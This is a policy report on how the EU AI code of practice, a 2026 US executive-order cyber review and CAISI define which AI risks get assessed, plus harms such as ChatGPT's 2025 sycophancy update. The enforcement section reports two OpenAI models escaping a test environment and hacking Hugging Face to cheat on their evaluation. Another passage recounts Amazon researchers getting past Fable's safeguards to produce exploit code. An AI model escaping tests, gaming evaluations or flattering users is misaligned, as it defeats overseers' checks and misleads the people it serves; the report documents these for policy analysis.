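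Adding questions about pathogens to the standard would be easy but would achieve little without changes to the rest of the system. Regulators would need access to models without their safeguards, and specialists to judge the results. They would also have to examine important new versions and models that the public can't use. Under the present rules, a company could build a model capable of major cyberattacks and run it internally for months without filing anything.

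## Europe's code of practice: the dispute over which risks must be assessed

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must assess the dangers themselves and report their conclusions to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The AI Office can investigate and fine a company, but companies do not need its approval to release a model. In China, by contrast, companies cannot release a chatbot until officials accept its answers.

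Most of the argument has been about which risks these companies must assess. The code of practice the Commission published in July 2025 lists four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. Large-scale discrimination was also on the list until the third draft.

### What the AI Act requires

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models. Developers must test these models, including by attacking their safeguards. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and hacking.

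Both sides of the later dispute could find support in the definition of systemic risk, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The definition covers harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, which seems to include discrimination and invasions of privacy. But the risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Many violations of rights don't require such capabilities, since even a crude program for sorting job applications can discriminate.

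The Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted over nine months with comments from companies and civil society. Signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show it another way. Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few developers whose models carry systemic risk.

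### From finding a risk to releasing the model

The safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a developer to complete a full four-step assessment before putting a model on the EU market.

1. **Identify the risks.** The developer lists the systemic risks that the model could pose and writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm.
2. **Analyse them.** It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities, using at least the skill that a realistic attacker would have.
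3. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** It compares the results with criteria it has set out in its own safety framework, and leaves a safety margin.
4. **Reduce any unacceptable risk.** It adds safeguards, restricts access or holds the model back, and then starts again from the first step.

The developer explains its reasoning in a Model Report, which it must send to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore not see the complete evidence until three weeks after the public starts using the model.

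Each signatory promises not to release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. But it writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, so two companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

### Four named risks and a search for others

Every signatory must assess four risks. Three match the catastrophic capabilities that CAISI looks for: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; and cyber offence. The fourth, harmful manipulation, means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Most American state laws on frontier models do not go that far.

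The developer must also search for other risks, drawing on a long list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment, economic security and sexual images of children. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on the model.

The company that makes Heron decides for itself whether to dismiss a possible harm. Suppose it considers two. Heron gives lower marks to job applicants who write in a regional dialect, and it can keep a depressed teenager talking for months in ways that make the depression worse. The company could dismiss the first because older models had the same bias. It would have more trouble dismissing the second if such long and convincing conversations depend on abilities that only the newest models have.

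A developer that accepts that the second harm is systemic may still apply a looser standard to it. For the four named risks, developers must define measurable levels of danger, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, they can use different criteria if such levels aren't suitable.

After release, the rules on reporting serious incidents do cover the wider harms. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A company that dismissed the teenager's depression as a risk before release would still have to report any serious harm that followed.

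### How discrimination left the mandatory list

| Version | Risks that every signatory had to assess | Status of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | Mandatory if large-scale |
| Second draft, winter 2024–25 | Five | Mandatory if large-scale and illegal |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Optional |
| Final code, July 2025 | Four | An example to consider in the search for other risks |

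DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists the use of models to automate AI research as the sixth risk in that draft. The drafters then moved it under loss of control, so the subject remained but no longer had its own heading.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) argued for including discrimination partly because a model's bias can affect large numbers of people if many organisations use it to automate important decisions, such as hiring. Privacy, surveillance and child abuse images were already in a weaker category of risks to consider.

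According to the same draft, the drafters chose risks by considering whether the harm would happen fast, whether it would be irreversible, whether a few people could do enormous damage, and whether a developer could meaningfully assess the risk. A pandemic caused by a released pathogen fits these considerations much better than discrimination does, because bias in lending or hiring usually builds up over thousands of separate decisions, few of which the model's developer sees.

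In the third draft, the drafters made assessing discrimination risks optional, explaining that such risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the final code as a compromise between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and people who wanted equal concern for rights. The compromise was uneven, because fundamental rights are one of the five types of risk in the search but appear among the four named risks only under manipulation.

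### The arguments over the shorter list

The European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that a model's reach should be enough to make its risks systemic. Thousands of products may rely on one frontier model, so an ordinary bias in that model does far more harm than the same bias in an obscure one. This is a good policy argument, but it fits the Act less well, because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions reach in addition to the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", not as an alternative to them.

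CDT's second argument is that discrimination can pass the drafters' own test. Researchers had found that larger language models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it. If frontier models still follow that pattern, the harm grows with capability. This seems a stronger reason to keep discrimination on the list, though a bias that grows with size may also exist in small models.

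CDT also doubted that other laws would do the job:

- Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to finished AI systems. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model has little power to change the model.
- Only public bodies and some private organisations must assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights.
- The risk assessments in the Digital Services Act apply only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
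- Data protection law covers some privacy risks, but regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a particular model.

In March 2025, some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission to object that a code of practice should not narrow a law that elected lawmakers had agreed. The objection has some merit, because the drafters were experts appointed by the Commission. But someone had to interpret "specific to", and under the Act itself a code was meant to help classify the risks.

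Groups representing authors, publishers and music producers had a different objection, that the code did too little to make developers respect copyright. The second draft would have required developers to check the copyright status of datasets they obtained from others, but the final code dropped this requirement. Because copyright had its own chapter, nobody had to decide whether it belonged on the same list of risks as biological weapons.

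The people who led the drafting of the safety chapter gave the clearest reasons for a narrow reading in a statement published with the final text. They said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models could cross the computing threshold within a few years, and wanted the Commission to say that the duties covered only risks specific to the frontier.

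Their warning suggests that the number of models covered may strain the AI Office more than the number of risks assessed in each. Suppose developers release ten such models a year and the office checks four risks in each, or 40 assessments. Adding five wider risks would raise the total to 90. If the list stayed at four risks but 150 models crossed the threshold, the total would be 600.

### Who signed and what they publish

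The first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, according to Euronews (2025). Anthropic is also on the Commission's list. TechInformed reported that no Chinese company was among the first to sign. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code would restrict innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", but it must still obey the Act.

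xAI signed only the safety chapter. Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code* quotes xAI's complaint that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules were an "over-reach". xAI might have refused the whole code if it had been a single document, so splitting the goals into chapters probably kept one frontier developer in the part about catastrophic risks, although Meta still didn't sign.

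Companies' public safety frameworks concentrate on severe harms. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the code made assessing that risk mandatory. In April 2025, before the code was final, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracked. Neither company's 2025 framework tracks discrimination or privacy, though both companies have other policies on them. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, draws mainly on the code and likewise addresses "potential catastrophic risks".

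Outside researchers have also followed the mandatory list. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a public index that grades models on existing safety tests. The index groups the tests under the code's four named risks, so readers who rely on it would learn little about discrimination.

Companies must describe their search for other risks in their Model Reports, which would show how serious that search was. But the AI Office receives these reports in confidence, and companies have to publish summaries only where necessary. The public therefore can't check how carefully a company considered discrimination.

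### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In September a spokesman said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

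An incident just before that date exposed a gap in the Act. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did it to cheat on their own evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan 2026). Loss of control and cyber offence are both on the mandatory list, but the case was legally unclear because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk 2026). The short list of risks did not help the AI Office here, because the danger arose during testing, before the rules generally apply. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators in Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

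The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Enforcement has therefore given visible attention to the catastrophic risks, but the incidents explain this at least as well as the code's list of risks does.

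The unit responsible had 36 staff in July and about 40 by the autumn. The people who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100, and AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks want 160 by 2030. With so few staff, the AI Office depends heavily on what developers tell it. An open letter from three civil society groups, several researchers and two members of Parliament asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) points out that developers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as decisions.

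According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office now also enforces rules on labelling chatbots and deepfakes, and bans on certain manipulative systems, for some of the largest AI products. These duties produce complaints from the public and violations that officials can count. If they took staff from the safety unit, the AI Office's other duties would be diluting its safety work, not the code's list of risks.

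### Whether other laws have caught the wider harms

The drafters' case for a short list depended on other laws, and those laws have had mixed results. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, so OpenAI must assess the service's effects on fundamental rights, elections and minors. The policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald, whose analysis Uuk summarises, sees that law as the main framework for such risks. But it doesn't regulate how a company trains the underlying model, and Böswald recommends that the teams enforcing the Digital Services Act and the AI Act connect their assessments. The Digital Services Act might not apply at all to a less popular service built on the same model.

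The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, delayed other protections. It postponed the rules for most high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside products that the EU already regulates. The duty to assess effects on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems also starts in December 2027. The drafters removed discrimination from the mandatory list more than two years before some of the replacement rules apply. Massa, Grech and Scicluna point out that the same law left the duties for general-purpose models in force.

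Lawmakers acted faster on sexual images. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent. A direct ban suits this harm better than listing it in the code, because nobody needs to estimate how much of it is acceptable. Discrimination is harder to ban this way because the same model may be fair in one use and biased in another.

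On paper, the two levels ensure that every developer that follows the code must assess and measure catastrophic risks. There is much less reason to think that the wider harms had to become optional to achieve this, since developers pay for most of the testing and could hire different people to test for bias. CDT noted that, under the third draft, outside assessors had no duty to look for risks that the developer had left out. Requiring assessors to check for such omissions, and developers to publish their reasons for dismissing a risk, would expose a careless search without adding any mandatory tests.

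## The US review of 2026: a narrow purpose and wide discretion

American officials consider fewer risks than the European code covers, but they have much more freedom to decide how to respond. In the review that President Trump ordered in 2026, they first assess whether a model is unusually good at cyberattacks. In June, worries about cyberattacks led the government to restrict two Anthropic models, which then went offline for nearly three weeks, and to delay an OpenAI launch by almost two weeks.

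### What the American and British institutes dropped in 2025

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Its mission was to advance the science of AI safety with companies, academics and civil society groups. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness. The new mission did not cover bias or discrimination.

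Britain had made a similar change a few months earlier, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would instead study the most serious risks. The institute still covered crime, including the use of AI to make sexual images of children, so the British list is somewhat wider than the American one.

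Lutnick presented the American change as an end to censorship and regulation carried out "under the guise of national security". The British government argued that better evidence on the most serious risks would help policymakers keep the country safe. Critics thought both governments were abandoning the people AI was already harming. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) argued that the two governments had turned research away from the best-documented harms, such as discrimination, because those harms do not threaten the state.

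Oduro's own account suggests that the American institute never did much about discrimination. At its first public workshop, in November 2023, officials proposed a working group on society and technology. Oduro asked that all the groups address bias. The officials did not do so, and the proposed group became a group on safety and security. The narrowing had begun under Biden, and the 2025 change probably ended less work on discrimination than the new mission suggests.

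CAISI also gained duties in 2025. It became industry's main contact in government, and Lutnick told it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. Under the administration's AI Action Plan, it examines Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda, among other things, so officials replaced one politically sensitive subject in the centre's work with another.

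### What Executive Order 14409 covers

The order followed an Anthropic announcement in April 2026. According to *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026), the company reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found flaws in every operating system and every web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations, eventually about 150, so they could fix their software.

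Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* also reports that the administration had considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it, while some in the industry wanted 14. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows 30. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought this was the only substantive difference, though BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the signed version also added the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted.

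The text in the Federal Register has five provisions that matter for scope.

| Provision | What it provides | Effect on the review |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, section 3(a) | Agencies develop a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" | Only skill at cyber tasks brings a model under the order |
| Threshold, section 3(a) | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models" | Outsiders can't see where the line is or when it moves |
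| Access, section 3(b) | Developers may give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners get it | There is no list of what officials may test in that time |
| No licensing, section 3(c) | Nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits | A developer can decline to take part without breaking the order |
| Other powers, section 5(a) | The order leaves each department's existing legal authority intact | The Commerce Department can still use export controls |

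The order covers only models with strong hacking abilities, but it does not confine officials to cyber tests once a model is covered. Heron would not be covered if it were excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking. If it were excellent at hacking, officials would get 30 days with it and could also test its abilities in biology or its answers about the president. A test for political bias would be hard to justify under the order's stated purpose of security and innovation, but no developer could go to court to enforce that limit.

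The 30 days also end when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no limit on the time between those two releases.

CAISI also tests models for biological and chemical weapons risks, under separate voluntary agreements with developers. It signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. The questions concern methods that could make either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, and the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases,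 according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose chemistry as the subject, which suggests that officials still want CAISI to look beyond cyberattacks.

Secrecy about the benchmark has a practical justification. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely, meaning that they do well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Criminals could also use a published threshold to identify which models are worth stealing. But secrecy also removes a check on scope, because the government could expand or narrow its review without telling anyone, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, adds that the criteria will not go through the public comment that normally comes with federal standards, and that an intelligence agency, rather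 than a civilian body such as NIST, will make the final decision on them.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework for developers' dealings with the government. The White House announced in early August that it had met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that officials would not say what was in the final version. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, though a White House official said this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" the framework.

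Only companies in the process can see the framework's details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and supports open models, sent staff to the August meetings, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had largely been left out. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

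The secrecy makes mission creep very hard to detect. Under NEPA, anyone could read an impact statement and see that it now included a chapter on noise. But if officials asked a developer to change how its model discusses elections, the public would learn of it only if someone disclosed the request.

### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of its new model on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic tested Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's institute and private firms in the weeks before the launch.

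Three days later, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. The department was using export controls, under which giving a foreigner access to a restricted technology can count as an export even inside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that these were minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that recalling models over such narrow gaps in safeguards would "essentially halt all new model deployments"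 if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

Anthropic later tested that claim by giving the same exploit task to eight other models, including older and weaker ones of its own, and all eight could do it. This is good evidence that the Amazon report did not show Fable giving attackers anything new, although it comes from the company with the most to gain from the finding. A better method of getting past the safeguards might still have exposed much more dangerous abilities, and that possibility may have been what worried officials.

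On 26 June the government let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned to the public the next day, 19 days after the directive. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests during ordinary programming more often than before.

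At the same time, Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It promised to lend staff, provide computing power for government research and quickly report serious misuse. These promises all concern security, but they show how much a developer may be willing to offer after losing its main product for a few weeks.

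### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Instead, at the government's request, it released the model to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reported that the list was secret and that nobody could apply to join it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the request "bad news" on social media, and the company said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

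A 12-day delay is short compared with the months that Chinese developers wait, but it still matters commercially. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that developers recover most of a frontier model's cost in its first few months, before competitors catch up and prices fall. If that period lasts four months, 12 days is about a tenth of it.

With GPT-5.6, the government asked for a delay before the public release, as in a pre-release review. With Fable, it acted after hundreds of millions of people already had access, because of a report from another company. Both cases concerned cyberattacks, which were the subject of the order. There is no public evidence that officials used either case to raise discrimination, child safety or political content, so on the record so far, the scope of the American review has not expanded.

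### Who made the decisions

The Commerce Department issued the directive, but the decision involved a much larger group. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes tense calls between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and officials including Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Amazon had taken its concerns to Bessent, although he did not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access.

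CAISI seems to have had only a marginal role. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which relies partly on unnamed sources, reports that the centre tested the model days before it went offline and that its director, Chris Fall, was briefed on the technical findings, but that the tests had little influence on the outcome. The administration has given a different account. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and pointed to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. He also confirmed that the departments of State, Defense and Energy had not formally reviewed the decision, and said that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

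Both accounts could be true, since officials can receive a technical assessment and then decide for other reasons. Transformer's version gets some support from Anthropic, which says CAISI's researchers tested both the safeguards Fable had in June and the improved ones, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own experts thought more highly of the original safeguards than the directive implied. CAISI has not published its findings, so outsiders cannot check this.

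The centre's position has weakened in other ways. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a legal fight with the Pentagon. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Fall, who replaced Burns, left after about three months, The Next Web reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

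Responsibility moved closer to the president in the autumn. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*), so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The White House announced a voluntary safety accord with the industry the same day. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force that includes Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

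By November officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, ABC News, 2026). The head of NIST was the centre's acting director. Critics fear that political staff could change or bury findings that embarrass the industry, according to the same story, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The second outcome is at least possible, given how little attention the centre got in June.

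### Whether the review amounts to licensing

Ball, who had worked for Trump's administration, had predicted trouble when Trump signed the order. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 release, he argued that a programme presented as voluntary testing had become a "de facto involuntary licensing" system. He added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

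The Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in August. It argued that the steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step had created one, and that the system lacked clear authority from Congress. It conceded that another administration might also have restricted Mythos and that the decision may have been legitimate, but it objected to the lack of rules. An administration that chooses trusted partners in secret could, for example, give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats.

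Administration officials deny that they are licensing models, and section 3(c) of the order supports that denial. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases, but he did not accept that more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path.

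Kessler's remark is the critics' best evidence, because the official who controls the tools described them as a reason to volunteer. Section 3(c) offers developers little protection against those tools, because it only rules out reading section 3 as a source of licensing power, and the export controls came from a different law.

Still, "licensing" may not be quite the right word for what happened. Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it releases anything, and Anthropic released Fable without formal approval. The government has shown that it can stop a release when it chooses to and that companies will comply, but two cases in one month can't establish that every frontier developer now has to wait for approval. For a company deciding whether to launch, though, the difference may be small, because the safest course in either case is to ask first.

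How this power affects the scope of review depends on who holds it later. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised the order on the day it was signed for treating AI as a security problem without requiring permission for every model. But Stout warned that a process built on classified tests could "grow teeth later". Officials could use it to pressure developers over lawful content, or to involve them in surveillance beyond what the law allows.

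Stout's concern applies to administrations of either party. Without changing the order, the current administration could issue the secret instructions about what models may say that the Center for American Progress fears, and a later one that cared about discrimination could tell a developer that its release would go more smoothly if it shared its bias test results.

### The foreign investment committee as a precedent

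The United States already has a confidential security review that expanded in roughly this way. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, examines foreign purchases of American businesses. President Ford created it in 1975 mainly to monitor investment. In 1988 Congress let the president block an acquisition that threatened "national security" and chose not to define that term.

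The committee's idea of security has grown considerably since then, and its practice changed before the law did. Early cases were mostly about defence suppliers and sensitive technology. In January 2018 Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company, dropped its purchase of MoneyGram after failing to win the committee's approval, reportedly because of worries about Americans' personal data. Congress added sensitive personal data to the law that August, along with some minority investments and property near military sites.

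The government went further when the Japanese company Nippon Steel sought to buy US Steel. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it that June on conditions that gave the government a say over moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, closing plants and sending jobs abroad. Those conditions look a lot like employment policy, and Japan is a close ally, though supporters can argue that a country needs steel in wartime.

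Courts had little to do with this growth. The law bars judges from reviewing the president's decision to block a deal, and most companies negotiate or withdraw rather than sue. In the best-known exception, Ralls, a Chinese-owned firm, challenged an order to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. The ruling did not limit what counts as a security risk.

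CFIUS shows that a review can widen through private bargaining with companies that want a quick answer, with hardly any lawsuits. The AI review resembles CFIUS more than NEPA. Like CFIUS, it is confidential, involves the Treasury and deals with firms that lose money while they wait. But CFIUS has a statute, fixed deadlines and a duty to report to Congress every year. Much of its expansion also came from changes that Congress debated and passed in 2007 and 2018. The AI review has none of those safeguards in law, although several bills would add some.

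### CAISI's budget and workload

The centre had about $15 million for 2026. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, listed the tasks that the AI Action Plan and Lutnick had given the centre and estimated what they would cost.

| Budget | Millions of dollars a year |
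|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | 15 |
| Limited version of the assigned tasks | 26 |
| White House request for 2027 | 27 |
| All the assigned tasks | 84 |
| British institute, approximately | 80–90 |

The British figure follows from two comparisons. Transformer puts the institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and the Associated Press puts CAISI's regular funding of $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. The Institute for Progress calculates that CAISI would get $850 million if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on this work as Britain does.

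The full $84 million would pay for four kinds of work, before computing, contractors and support staff:

- $24.6 million to develop tests and standards
- $13.7 million to run the tests and follow developments in the United States and abroad
- $10.2 million to share findings, work with industry and influence international standards
- $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government.

About a quarter of this direct cost therefore has little to do with testing models. The estimate puts the full cost of one technical employee at around $350,000 a year, so CAISI's 2026 budget would pay for about 43 such people if it bought no computing power. They would have to test American models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, study Chinese models, draft standards, advise other agencies and represent the country abroad.

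This is a form of dilution, caused by extra work rather than added harms. The government cut the list of harms in 2025 and then gave the centre other tasks without enough money to do them. Under the limited version of the budget, the Institute for Progress would keep the tests for weapons and cyberattacks and drop much of the work with industry and foreign governments. A director who did the same could protect the original purpose even with very little money, unless the commerce secretary insisted on the other tasks.

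There are signs that the shortage affects results. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos describe several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer. CAISI may have reported its findings privately or in classified form, so this comparison could be unfair. Britain's institute also has no power to block a model, but it has closer links to the rest of its government, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI's staff have no comparable position. An $84 million budget would give them better tests, but no law obliges anyone in Washington to act on what they find.

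## Harms that tests for catastrophic capabilities did not catch

A bigger budget would help CAISI find models that hackers or terrorists could use to do serious damage. But the centre would still not look for chatbots that encourage users' delusions. The best evidence for a wider review comes from an OpenAI update that caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, the deaths of young people who had confided in chatbots, and the sexualised images that people made with xAI's Grok.

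### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

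A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the company's usual checks before a release:

- automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of personality
- safety tests that could block a launch, mostly concerned with malicious users but also covering answers about suicide and health
- tests for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, if the model might be a frontier model
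- hands-on "vibe checks" by experienced staff
- a trial with a small number of users.

None of the tests that could have stopped OpenAI from launching its new version of GPT-4o measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not made it an explicit part of hands-on testing. Some of the expert testers still reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The automated results looked good and trial users liked the new version, so OpenAI released it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was to give these results more weight than the testers' concerns.

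The user trial was a poor check because most people enjoy flattery. That same preference helped cause the problem, because OpenAI had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy under control. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use changes over time.

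OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. By Sunday 27 April its staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The episode lasted roughly five days.

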